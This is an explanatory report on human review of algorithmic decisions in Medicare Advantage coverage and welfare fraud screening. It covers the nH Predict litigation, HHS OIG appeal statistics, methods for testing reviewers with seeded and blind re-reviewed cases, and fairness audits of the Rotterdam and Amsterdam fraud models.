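An organization should never judge reviewers by how often they agree with the software or how many requests they deny. Instead, it can have a second reviewer independently decide a sample of their cases, and count wrong denials as seriously as wrong approvals. The people who set reviewers' workloads and bonuses should not also be responsible for meeting a savings target. Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not cover pay or targets, so a system could meet the article's design requirements even if the people overseeing it have an incentive to agree with it.

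### The nH Predict case

The best-documented dispute about this kind of pressure concerns naviHealth, which manages care after hospital stays for several Medicare Advantage insurers. It began working for UnitedHealthcare's plans in July 2019, and UnitedHealthcare's parent, UnitedHealth Group, bought it in May 2020.

Its tool, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility, how much function she will regain and how much help she will need at home. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* reports that the tool searches millions of medical records for patients with a similar diagnosis, age and state of health, and bases its predictions on what happened to those patients. Stanford Health Policy notes that tools that predict when a patient can leave a rehabilitation hospital rarely have data about support at home, so an estimate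 for the average patient may be badly wrong for someone who lives alone.

According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses the prediction to help set the date of the next review. On that date, the coordinator collects the facility's notes and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director, who is a physician. Coordinators may not issue denials. NaviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors, who receive eight to twelve weeks of training.

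On paper, this is the approvals-only design, with trained physicians at the last step. But coordinators weren't free to approve, according to an investigation by the news site STAT. Internal documents showed that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the tool predicted, the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered reports. Employees who didn't keep to the predictions risked dismissal, according to *Denied by AI*, the Online News Association's page about STAT's series.

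For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, a coordinator had almost no room for judgment. If it applied to the average across many patients, she could extend one stay, but she or a colleague would have had to shorten another. Either way, the target gave her an incentive to refer patients around the predicted date, regardless of what was in their notes. Even if the medical director then decided each referred case conscientiously, the prediction would already have influenced whose coverage was questioned and when.

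UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides anything. In 2023 it told STAT that the tool is "used as a guide", as Kelly reports in *Suit Accuses UnitedHealth of Using AI to Wrongfully Deny MA Care*. In its court filing, the company says that coordinators set review dates by their own clinical judgment, that Medicare requires periodic assessments anyway, and that only physicians deny coverage, without relying on the tool.

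In June 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, the tool predicted that one patient would need 16.6 days in a nursing facility, according to the patient's records. The patient's lawyer told the Senate Subcommittee that naviHealth denied further coverage on day 17. This close match proves little alone, because an accurate prediction would also match the day coverage should end. Better evidence would be how often coordinators gave more days to patients who clearly still needed care on the predicted date.

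The rise in denials is also weaker evidence than it first appears. UnitedHealthcare refused 1.4% of requests for admission to nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, after naviHealth took over those decisions. But its denial rate for admission to inpatient rehabilitation facilities also rose, from 43.6% to 71.4%, and UnitedHealth says naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for those admissions. The figures also cover only admissions, whereas the main allegation is that the tool cut stays short. UnitedHealth says coordinators have not used the tool in any part of prior authorization since May 2023, which implies they used it in some way before then.

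### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In November 2023 his estate and another family sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota, and they hope to represent everyone who lost coverage because of the nH Predict tool. In the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), where both sides summarize the case, the plaintiffs accuse the company of forcing its nurses and physicians to follow the tool precisely. The company replies that physicians made every decision.

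In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed because UnitedHealthcare's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court can therefore examine who made the decisions, but not whether Lokken needed more care.

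The plaintiffs needed internal documents to answer that question. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota granted much of their request in its *Order* (2026) of 9 March. UnitedHealth must produce documents on how nH Predict works, what it was supposed to achieve, and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. It must also produce the records of its internal AI Review Board and any projections of how much buying naviHealth would save on this type of care. Finally, it must produce records of performance evaluations, pay and discipline, going back to November 2017, for coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care after a hospital stay.

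The court did not require the company to hand over the tool's source code, data, rules or medical guidelines. This limit probably does little harm to the plaintiffs' case. The code could show how the tool arrived at 16.6 days, but the plaintiffs need the personnel records to find out what happened to a coordinator who approved 25. With the records from before July 2019, they can compare how naviHealth treated its staff before and after it began working for UnitedHealthcare.

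The plaintiffs also have to show what the breach cost them. They argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) that members overpaid for plans that promised decisions by physicians and delivered something else. UnitedHealth wants to reply with the filed-rate doctrine, which broadly prevents courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. On 1 September the court let the company add this defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). In 2025 the plaintiffs proposed being ready for trial in September 2027, but other deadlines may also change. The court had not yet ruled on whether nH Predict or the physicians made the decisions.

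Two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) asked UnitedHealthcare in a July letter whether it still prohibits AI from making final denials, and what it had done since October 2025 to prevent predictive tools from unduly influencing clinicians. A company could have that prohibition and still have a target like the one STAT described. In 2024 the Subcommittee had recommended that Medicare require the committees that govern insurers' prior authorization to write rules against undue influence from predictive tools.

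### Ben Green's critique of human oversight

Ben Green, who researches technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress that staff can disagree with it, and others require "meaningful" human input. He found little reason in the research to think people can do what these policies expect.

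He concludes that such policies legitimize flawed systems. Legislators who know that a fraud model makes many mistakes might refuse to allow it. If the agency promises that a caseworker will check every flag, they may accept it, even though nobody has shown that caseworkers can recognize a wrong flag. When an eligible family then loses its benefits, the vendor can say that its product only gives advice, and the agency can blame the caseworker. Cigna and UnitedHealth have both answered criticism of their software by pointing to the doctors who handle cases after the software does.

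Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm before using it, by explaining why an algorithm is suitable for the decision and presenting evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review this justification and could refuse approval. If tests showed that caseworkers miss most of a model's errors, the agency could not count them as a safeguard. It would have to improve the model, use it for something less harmful, or give it up.

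People do sometimes catch errors, as the Allegheny County screeners did when the software showed them scores that were too low. This limits Green's claim about what people can do, but it is consistent with his proposal, because an agency with similar evidence could present it.

Another reply is that a reviewer has purposes besides accuracy. The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price describe several in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), including giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the person affected and bearing legal responsibility. A claimant may reasonably want to explain herself to someone before she loses her income, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. These purposes justify having a reviewer, but not relying on one to correct a bad model.

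The lawsuits suggest a third answer, which is that a requirement for human review can give companies an excuse but also give patients something to enforce, although only after the harm and years of litigation. The Lokken plaintiffs still have a case because the insurer promised that people would decide, and California's rule that a licensed professional must decide helped the Cigna plaintiffs in the same way. Without that promise and that rule, both companies could have defended the software openly, and the patients might have had no claim.

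Approval in advance has weaknesses too. It can be hasty, as it was for Arkansas's home care algorithm, and US federal agencies can grant themselves waivers from the tests that high-impact AI is supposed to pass. Green's proposal also concerns government, so a regulator would have to take the public's role in approving a private insurer's system. While an agency gathers evidence, people still depend on the old process, which may be slow and make mistakes.

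Green's main demand still holds despite these objections, because an agency that cites human review as a safeguard should be able to show that the review works. The agency can also keep the reviewer for the other reasons. For example, before a welfare agency uses a fraud score, it could test caseworkers on several hundred old claims with known answers, including some with deliberately wrong scores, under the workload they will have in practice. If the caseworkers suspend most of the eligible claimants whom the score wrongly flags, the agency should not let that score trigger a suspension.

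## Measuring whether the review works

Caseworkers who do well in a test before launch may do worse six months later, when they have a backlog and have grown used to agreeing with the score. An insurer or agency therefore has to keep checking the review after launch, and has to check the decisions themselves. In November 2026 UnitedHealth published an audit of how its insurance arm writes the clinical policies behind its coverage decisions, and reported few faults. The audit did not cover how staff apply those policies, according to Pifer Parduhn's *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (2026). An insurer can have sound policies and still deny care wrongly because nobody opens the patient's file.

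### What to record about each case

According to the ICO's *Human review*, organizations should log what reviewers decide, any steps they take to challenge or override the system, and what they considered in reaching the decision. A fuller log would hold six things, each of which has limits as evidence:

| Record | What an auditor can learn from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown, with the software version | Whether the reviewer agreed with the software | Whether the advice influenced her |
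| Files and pages opened | Which documents she never looked at | Whether she read the ones she opened |
| Time on the case | Whether she had time to read the file | How she spent that time |
| Decision, and any provisional decision she entered before seeing the advice | How often she changed her mind | Which of the two decisions was right |
| Written reason | Which facts and criteria she cited | Whether they were her real reasons |
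| Later outcome, such as an appeal or a finished fraud investigation | Some of the mistakes | Mistakes in cases that nobody followed up |

Records of how long reviewers spent on a case and which files they opened are better at exposing approval without review than at proving real review. A physician who had a 200-page record open for 20 seconds did not read it, but having it open for 20 minutes does not prove that she did. These records also become less useful once managers set targets based on them, because staff can leave a file open while they do something else.

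Averages can hide nominal sign-off. In an ICO recruitment example, a hiring manager weighs up the successful candidate's answers but rejects another candidate with one click because of a low automated score. If a benefits office spends ten minutes on each of 900 approvals and ten seconds on each of 100 refusals, the average is about nine minutes per case. An agency should therefore report every measure separately for adverse decisions.

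Outcome data are missing for many of the cases that matter most. When an insurer refuses to pay for an operation and the patient goes without, nobody finds out how she would have done with it. When a welfare agency suspends a claimant's benefits, it doesn't learn whether the claimant was eligible unless someone completes the investigation.

### Why an override rate is ambiguous

The override rate is the easiest measure to calculate, and organizations often cite it as proof that their reviewers think for themselves. In the notation used earlier, *a* is the share of recommendations that are right, *c* is the share of wrong ones that reviewers correct, and *r* is the share of right ones that they change to something wrong. If every change to a wrong recommendation corrects it, then:

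override rate = (1 − *a*)*c* + *ar*

Very different reviews can produce the same result. Each row below describes 10,000 recommendations and an override rate of 2%:

| System and reviewer | Wrong recommendations | Corrected | Right ones changed | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system errs in 2% of cases and the reviewer is flawless | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| The system errs in 10% and the reviewer catches a fifth of the errors | 1,000 | 200 | 0 | 800 |
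| The system errs in 5% and the reviewer changes only right recommendations | 500 | 0 | 200 | 700 |

A change in the override rate is just as hard to interpret. If the rate doubles after a vendor updates the software, the reviewers may have become more careful or the software may have become worse.

The override rate becomes useful when someone also knows how often the software is wrong. The invented disclosure record for the therapy software gives both figures. In a validation on past requests, the software recommended too few sessions in 8% of cases. If that rate held for the 12,000 requests in the first half of 2026, about 960 recommendations were too low. All of these would be among the 3,000 requests that the software referred to physicians, because it approved the other 9,000 in full. Physicians changed the recommendation in 450 of the 3,000, an override rate of 15%. Even if every change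 corrected an error, physicians would have missed about 510 of the 960 errors, more than half. Someone who looked only at the override rate might have thought the review was working well.

### Seeded cases

A seeded case looks like any other file in the queue, but specialists have already agreed on the right answer. If the software's recommendation in that file is wrong, the organization can see whether the reviewer notices. Her detection rate is the share of these errors she catches.

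Suppose a reviewer receives 20 seeded errors and catches none. Her true detection rate could still be above zero, because she may have been unlucky. If her rate is *d*, the chance that she misses all 20 is (1 − *d*)²⁰. At a rate of 14%, that chance is 0.86²⁰, or 4.9%, and it is smaller at higher rates. The organization can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that she catches fewer than about 14% of such errors.

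Twenty cases are enough to identify a reviewer who catches almost nothing, but too few to distinguish a good reviewer from a mediocre one. If a reviewer catches 15 of the 20, the 95% confidence interval for her detection rate runs from 51% to 91%. If she catches 75 of 100, the interval narrows to between 65% and 83%.

Collecting that many cases takes time. A reviewer who handles 400 files a month, with one seeded error in every 100, needs five months to see 20. The organization could seed more errors, but she would then meet them more often than usual and might become more alert. A whole department is easier to judge, because 25 such reviewers would together see 100 seeded errors a month.

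Some seeded cases should carry a correct recommendation. Otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. With both kinds of case, the organization can estimate *c* and *r* and then work out how often the software is wrong in real cases:

share of wrong recommendations = (override rate − *r*) ÷ (*c* − *r*)

If reviewers override 6% of real recommendations, catch 50% of deliberately seeded errors and wrongly change 2% of correct recommendations, then the software is wrong in about 8% of real cases, which is (6% − 2%) ÷ (50% − 2%). Reviewers miss half of those errors.

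Testing reviewers with seeded errors works only if those errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. Reviewers can easily catch a summary that gives the wrong patient's name, but they may miss one that leaves out a therapist's warning. The best errors to seed are those the organization has already found in its own decisions, although these tend to be easier to spot than the ones it missed.

### Safeguards for seeding

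The ICO lists "mystery shopping", in which an organization deliberately gives reviewers misleading information, as an option. This can do harm in a department that decides on people's care or income if the organization is careless.

The organization should build seeded cases from closed files, with names and other identifying details changed. It should never alter the advice on a live claim, because an error the reviewer missed would become a real denial. The system also has to keep the decision on a seeded case from triggering a letter, a stopped payment or a fraud referral. A conscientious reviewer may call the surgeon named in the file, so the number should reach the people running the test.

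Seeded cases also take time that reviewers would have spent on real patients. If one file in 100 is a test, the department needs about 1% more staff to keep the queue moving at the same speed.

The organization should tell reviewers that it seeds test cases and how it will use the results, but not which cases are tests. If managers use the scores mainly for discipline, reviewers have a reason to look for the test cases and warn one another about them. Ranking staff on 20 cases each would also be unfair because the confidence intervals are so wide. One reviewer with a very low score may need training, but if the whole department scores badly, the more likely causes are the workload, how the screen presents the advice, or errors that nobody could find in the time available. After the test, reviewers should see the cases they missed.

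### Blind re-review

An organization can seed only the kinds of error it has thought of. To find others, it can have a second qualified person re-decide a random sample of real cases. The second reviewer works from the original file and does not see the software's output, the first decision or the reasons for it. The sample should include both approvals and denials so that she cannot infer the first decision from a case's inclusion.

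Competent reviewers also disagree with each other. The organization can measure how often by having two reviewers, working blind, decide the same sample of files. If they disagree on 8% of the files, and a re-reviewer disagrees with 8% of the original decisions, her result is no evidence that the first review was worse than her own.

The best American model for such a study comes from HHS OIG, the federal health department's inspector general, which audits Medicare. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), investigators drew a random sample of the prior authorization denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts and physicians examined 247 case files. An estimated 13.3% of the denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%).

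Because the sample was random, it included patients who never appealed. By the study's estimates, insurers reversed only about a fifth of these questionable denials within three months. In 2014–2016, insurers reversed about 75% of appealed denials, according to earlier work by the same office. The periods differ, but the gap between 13% and 75% suggests that an overturn rate is not a reliable measure of the share of denials that are wrong.

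The study was not blind, since investigators asked insurers to explain each denial and the coding experts examined those explanations. The procedure also favored upholding denials. If one physician found a service unnecessary, the denial normally stood, but rejecting it required three physicians to agree that the service was necessary. A blind study with the same standard for either finding might have found more wrong denials.

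HHS OIG also encountered disagreement about which standard to apply. Some insurers had refused a scan because the patient had not had an X-ray first. Medicare's rules did not include that requirement, and the guidance at the time did not make clear whether insurers could add it. An organization that plans a re-review should decide beforehand which criteria reviewers will use.

Medicare's annual audits also check samples of denials. At the time of the study, however, CMS did not use them to calculate a rate of inappropriate denials, so the public could not compare insurers or see whether they were improving.

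### The inspector general's 2026 study of nursing facility requests

Most outsiders cannot re-review an insurer's files, so they have to rely on appeals. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) has the largest recent set of figures. It covers requests in June 2024 to admit patients to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy, often after a hospital stay. The 19 insurers in the study denied 12% of these requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the decisions appealed.

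The contractor naviHealth handled half of all requests. It denied 14% of them, while insurers that decided requests themselves denied 11% and other contractors denied 9%. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that people appealed.

Most patients did not appeal, and nobody knows how their appeals would have ended, so it does not follow that 95% of the denials were wrong. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* (2026), a response by an association of nonprofit providers of care for older people, comes close to that conclusion when it treats naviHealth's 97% as the rate at which algorithms "get the decision wrong".

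For every 10,000 requests, the insurers issued 1,200 denials. People appealed 216 of them and won about 205 times. The other 984 denials stood without a challenge. If the insurers would have upheld all 984 on appeal, they would have reversed 205 of the 1,200 denials, or 17%. If they would have reversed all 984, the total would be 1,189, or 99%. In general, if patients appeal a share *p* of denials and win a share *w* of those appeals, the share that insurers would reverse if everyone appealed lies between:

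*pw* and *pw* + (1 − *p*)

Neither extreme is likely. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which suggests that the true figure is below 95%. But some patients with strong cases don't appeal because they are too ill, have no one to help them, or don't know they can.

Re-reviewing a small sample of denials would greatly narrow the estimated share that were wrong. Suppose blind reviewers checked a random 200 of the unappealed denials and found that 20 were wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate among all unappealed denials would be about 6% to 15%. If each of the 205 successful appeals also counts as an error, the share of all denials that were wrong would be between 22% and 29%, compared with 17% to 99% before the re-review.

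The inspector general plans to check medical records in a sample of cases in a project announced in May 2026, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations’ Use of Prior Authorization for Post-Acute Care* (2024), and expects to finish the series in fiscal year 2028.

### The "90% error rate"

The much-quoted claim that naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, has a 90% error rate comes from the Lokken lawsuit. The plaintiffs make the claim in paragraph 1 of their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) and explain it in paragraph 47, where they say "upon information and belief" that over 90% of denials "are reversed" through the insurer's internal appeals or by federal administrative law judges. The quoted legal phrase "upon information and belief" means that a party believes something but does not know it first-hand.

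Taken literally, the explanation conflicts with another of the plaintiffs' claims, that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Insurers can't reverse 90% of denials on appeal if almost nobody appeals, so the plaintiffs must mean 90% of appealed denials. With a 0.2% appeal rate, the formula above gives a range from 0.2% to nearly 100%, which is too wide to be useful. The 0.2% figure comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which serve a different population from Medicare Advantage.

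The 2026 study supports the narrower claim, since insurers reversed more than 90% of the nursing facility denials that people appealed. It does not show how accurate nH Predict is, because it covers only requests for admission, and UnitedHealth says naviHealth had stopped using the tool for those requests before June 2024.

An error rate should also count all of a system's outputs, including those that led to approval. In the 2026 study, insurers approved 8,800 of 10,000 requests, so even if all 1,200 denials were wrong, they would make up 12% of the decisions. Measuring nH Predict's error rate would require comparing its predicted days with the days patients needed, as judged by physicians who had not seen the prediction.

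### The insurers' reply

AHIP, the health insurers' trade association, objected that the inspector general gave no reasons for the denials (Connole, 2026, *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*). Insurers may have denied some requests because a document was missing or a facility was outside their network, without judging the patient's medical need. AHIP says insurers often reverse a denial because the doctor's office later sends what it left out.

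Accounting for this objection could make the estimated minimum error rate much lower. If 60% of the 205 successful appeals depended on new documents, only 82 reversals would show that the first decision was wrong on the evidence the insurer had. Such errors would then make up between 7% and 89% of denials.

But missing documents are unlikely to be the whole explanation. In some of the 2019 denials, insurers said the file did not contain enough evidence, and HHS OIG's reviewers found that it did. In one case, an insurer asked for records of a patient's earlier use of a drug and then refused the drug, although it already had those records. Even where a document was missing, the denial delayed care. According to LeadingAge, patients in the 2026 study waited an average of six days for the result of an appeal, often in a hospital bed.

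Insurers may also reverse denials for reasons unrelated to the evidence. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) points out that an appeal the insurer rejects goes to an independent reviewer, and that the plan's public quality rating falls if the reviewer overturns the denial. An insurer that expects few appeals might therefore prefer to concede them. The trade news site Healthcare Dive reports that UnitedHealth received 42% of the nursing facility appeals and reversed its decision in 99.7% of them. That rate could result from a policy of conceding nearly every appeal, but also from very poor first decisions.

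Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, told Connole that insurers should have to record an explanation for every reversal. The explanations would show whether a denial was wrong from the start or was reversed because a billing code was corrected or the patient's condition changed. An insurer could add a category for appeals that it conceded without looking at the file again. Recording these reasons would cost little and settle much of the dispute between AHIP and the inspector general.

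The industry's other main objection is that the figures are old. The Better Medicare Alliance, which lobbies for Medicare Advantage, says insurers have dropped about 6.5 million prior authorizations since 2024, including more than 15% of those in Medicare Advantage, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OIG*. Dropping these requirements could reduce the number of denials without improving the remaining reviews.

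### Lower overturn rates for more expensive care

A companion study, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers two more expensive kinds of care after a hospital stay. Insurers reversed 43% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation facilities and 36% for long-term care hospitals. Together with the denial and appeal rates that KFF gives for all three kinds of care, these figures work out as follows for every 10,000 requests:

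| | Skilled nursing facility | Inpatient rehabilitation | Long-term care hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denials | 1,200 (12%) | 5,400 (54%) | 6,500 (65%) |
| Appeals | 216 (18%) | 1,674 (31%) | 2,340 (36%) |
| Reversals | 205 (95%) | 720 (43%) | 842 (36%) |
| Share of denials that insurers would reverse if everyone appealed | 17% to 99% | 13% to 82% | 13% to 77% |

The overturn rate alone can understate problems with denials. Long-term care hospitals had the lowest overturn rate, but patients seeking that care won about four times as many reversals per 10,000 requests as patients seeking a nursing facility, because insurers denied a much larger share of their requests.

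The lower overturn rates could mean that the first decisions were better, or that insurers defend their denials harder when more money is at stake. KFF puts the average Medicare payment in 2023 at $43,000 for a stay in a long-term care hospital and $16,000 for a skilled nursing facility. At this stage of an appeal the insurer reviews its own decision, so a low overturn rate may reflect good initial reviews or poor appeal reviews. Among individual insurers, the overturn rate for rehabilitation ranged from 14% to 86%, and readers can't tell from these figures whether the insurer at 14% was the best or the worst.

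Some comparisons are also unreliable because they involve few requests. TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests* reports that Highmark Health denied 73% of requests for long-term care hospitals, slightly more than UnitedHealth, but received only 63 requests that month.

The inspector general recommended that CMS regularly collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and any contractor involved. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation. It is running a pilot and expects to require more detailed data starting in 2027, but KFF expects that those data won't be available for several years.

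### What to measure and when to act

An insurer or agency can use the six indicators below to cover the main ways a review can fail. The thresholds are illustrative, since the right level depends on how much harm a wrong decision does. The organization should set its own thresholds before it sees any results, because it is easy to find excuses for a bad figure afterwards.

| Measure | Trigger | Action |
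|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors that would deny or cut support | Reviewers catch fewer than 80 of 100 | Stop the software from recommending adverse decisions until a new test succeeds |
| Seeded cases with right recommendations | Reviewers wrongly change more than 5 of 100 | Check the criteria and the training |
| Blind re-review of 200 adverse decisions each quarter, including unappealed ones | More than 10 are wrong | Correct them, find the common cause and enlarge the sample |
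| Override rate, compared with the software's tested error rate | Reviewers change fewer recommendations than the software gets wrong, or the rate shifts sharply after an update | Re-review a sample of the recommendations they accepted |
| Original file opened before an adverse decision | Any case where the reviewer did not open it | Hold the decision and have another person review it |
| Reversals on appeal, with the reason for each | Three reversals with the same cause where the evidence was already on file | Search for the same error in denials that nobody appealed |

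The 5% limit on wrong adverse decisions would be too strict if blind reviewers disagree with each other on 8% of files. The organization can then send disputed files to a panel of three, as the inspector general did, and count only those where the panel agrees that the decision was wrong.

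## Auditing a fraud or eligibility model for error and unequal treatment

Blind re-review can show how many of an agency's final decisions were wrong, but not whether the agency investigated the right people. A fraud model could send three times as many correct claimants from one group as from another to an investigation, and every final decision could still be right. To find such differences, an auditor has to examine how the model selects people, in this order:

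1. Define the harm. With a fraud model it is usually a needless investigation, and with an eligibility model a wrong refusal. The harm determines which error rate matters most.
2. Obtain the model and the data. With a working copy of the model, the auditor can change one fact about a claimant and see whether the score moves. To count mistakes, she also needs the results of investigations, broken down by characteristics such as age, sex and nationality.
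3. Find a trustworthy measure of the right answer. Someone has to establish which claims really contained errors, including claims that the model did not flag.
4. Compute the error rates for each group, and report the number of people behind each rate.
5. Compare the results with what staff achieved without the model. A biased model may still be fairer than the caseworkers it replaces, and a fair one may find no more errors than they did.

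### Why past investigations mislead

Agencies usually train fraud models on past investigations because those are the cases whose outcomes they know. But these records reflect whom staff chose to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined a model that Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to select welfare recipients for investigation. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% of recipients whom the city had picked at random. Age was the most important factor in the score, even though people under 27 made up only 0.4% of the training data (52 people), compared with almost 7% of recipients.

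The way cases reach investigators can also create a false pattern. Suppose anonymous tips uncover more fraud than other kinds of investigation, and most tips are about women. A model trained on the results will associate being a woman with fraud, even if women and men cheat equally often.

The fraud labels used to audit a model may be unreliable. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency estimated fraud in a benefit for parents of sick children by checking a random sample of applications. It counted an application as fraud if two or more days were wrong, without establishing whether the parent had intended to cheat. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine*, this rule classed nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes as fraud. A four-day cut-off would have reduced the share to just over 6%.

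An auditor needs to check a random sample of claims against a definition of error she set beforehand. She can then estimate how common errors are in each group and how many the model misses. If she checks 1,000 claims from a group and finds 50 with errors, the true rate is probably between about 4% and 6.5%. Reviewers should not know which claims the model flagged, because they may search those files harder.

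Random checks also burden people who have done nothing wrong. The agency can limit the burden by using records it already holds, asking for as few documents as possible and continuing to pay during the check.

### Two groups with the same precision

Suppose a welfare agency runs a fraud model on two groups of 10,000 claimants. For simplicity, assume the auditor knows exactly how many claims in each group contain errors.

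| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with real errors | 1,000 | 500 |
| Correct claims | 9,000 | 9,500 |
| Claims flagged | 1,000 | 400 |
| Flagged claims with real errors | 210 | 84 |
| Correct claims flagged | 790 | 316 |
| Precision (share of flags that are right) | 21% | 21% |
| Detection rate (share of errors flagged) | 21% | 16.8% |
| False positive rate (share of correct claims flagged) | 8.8% | 3.3% |

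The agency can correctly point out that a flag is equally reliable in both groups. But a claimant in group A whose claim is correct is still 2.6 times as likely to be investigated as a claimant in group B whose claim is correct.

The measures are linked by a formula. Let *e* be the share of claims with errors, *d* the detection rate and *q* the precision. Then:

false positive rate = [*e* ÷ (1 − *e*)] × [(1 − *q*) ÷ *q*] × *d*

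If two groups have the same precision and detection rate, their false positive rates can differ only through how common errors are in each group. The ratio of cases with errors to cases without is 0.111 in group A and 0.053 in group B, so group A's false positive rate would be 2.1 times as high. Precision, detection rate and false positive rate can all be equal across the groups only if errors are equally common in both, if every flag is right, or if the model detects nothing.

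The formula also lets an auditor split the gap into two factors. The first, 2.1, comes from the difference in how often the two groups make errors. The second, 1.25, comes from the model detecting a larger share of the errors in group A, which the agency can't attribute to how often each group makes them.

Even random selection would fail the test of equal precision. If the agency picked 10% of claimants at random, it would investigate 10% of correct claimants and find 10% of the errors in each group, but its precision would be 10% in group A and 5% in group B.

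A more accurate model can narrow the gaps between groups in both precision and false positive rates, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the tradeoff when it writes that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. But no adjustment can make every measure equal while the model still makes mistakes and the groups differ in how often their claims are wrong, so the agency has to choose which measure to put first. When the harm is a needless investigation, the false positive rate is the natural choice because it measures a correct claimant's risk of facing one.

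An unequal model can still be better for both groups than the alternative. To find the same 294 errors by lottery, the agency would have to investigate 3,920 people. The number of correct claimants investigated would rise from 790 to 1,764 in group A and from 316 to 1,862 in group B. This argument holds only if the model finds errors much more efficiently than the alternative, and the agency has to show that it does with real results.

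### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam began designing in 2019 to take over the screening of welfare applications. Caseworkers screen every application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted the model to flag fewer people and find a higher share of real errors. After the national childcare benefits scandal, it also wanted to prove that such a model could be fair.

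The city chose a type of model that lets staff see how each input affects the score. Smart Check used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can reveal ethnicity. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and it flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

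The city consulted its Participation Council, a committee of 15 that included benefit recipients and their advocates, and dropped some inputs in response to the council's criticism. In March 2022, the council asked the city to end the experiment, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued.

For its main test of fairness, the city chose the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports calculated this and three other measures for the first version:

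| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of correct applicants wrongly flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three measures and better on one. The city's chosen measure also made the gap look smaller. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but among applicants with nothing to investigate, they were 70% more likely. These percentages can't describe ordinary applicants, because they imply that about half of each group deserved investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only around 7% of recipients.

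The model also wrongly flagged applicants with non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with Western nationality, and men 14% more often than women. The city then tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those of people with Western nationality and less to those of people with non-Western nationality. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

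However, the gap between parents and other applicants grew in the share of flags that were wrong. The first version had already wrongly flagged parents more often. The city hadn't tested for this disparity. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that correcting the results for migrants as a whole could still leave migrant women worse off.

In mid-2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences for the applicants. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men.

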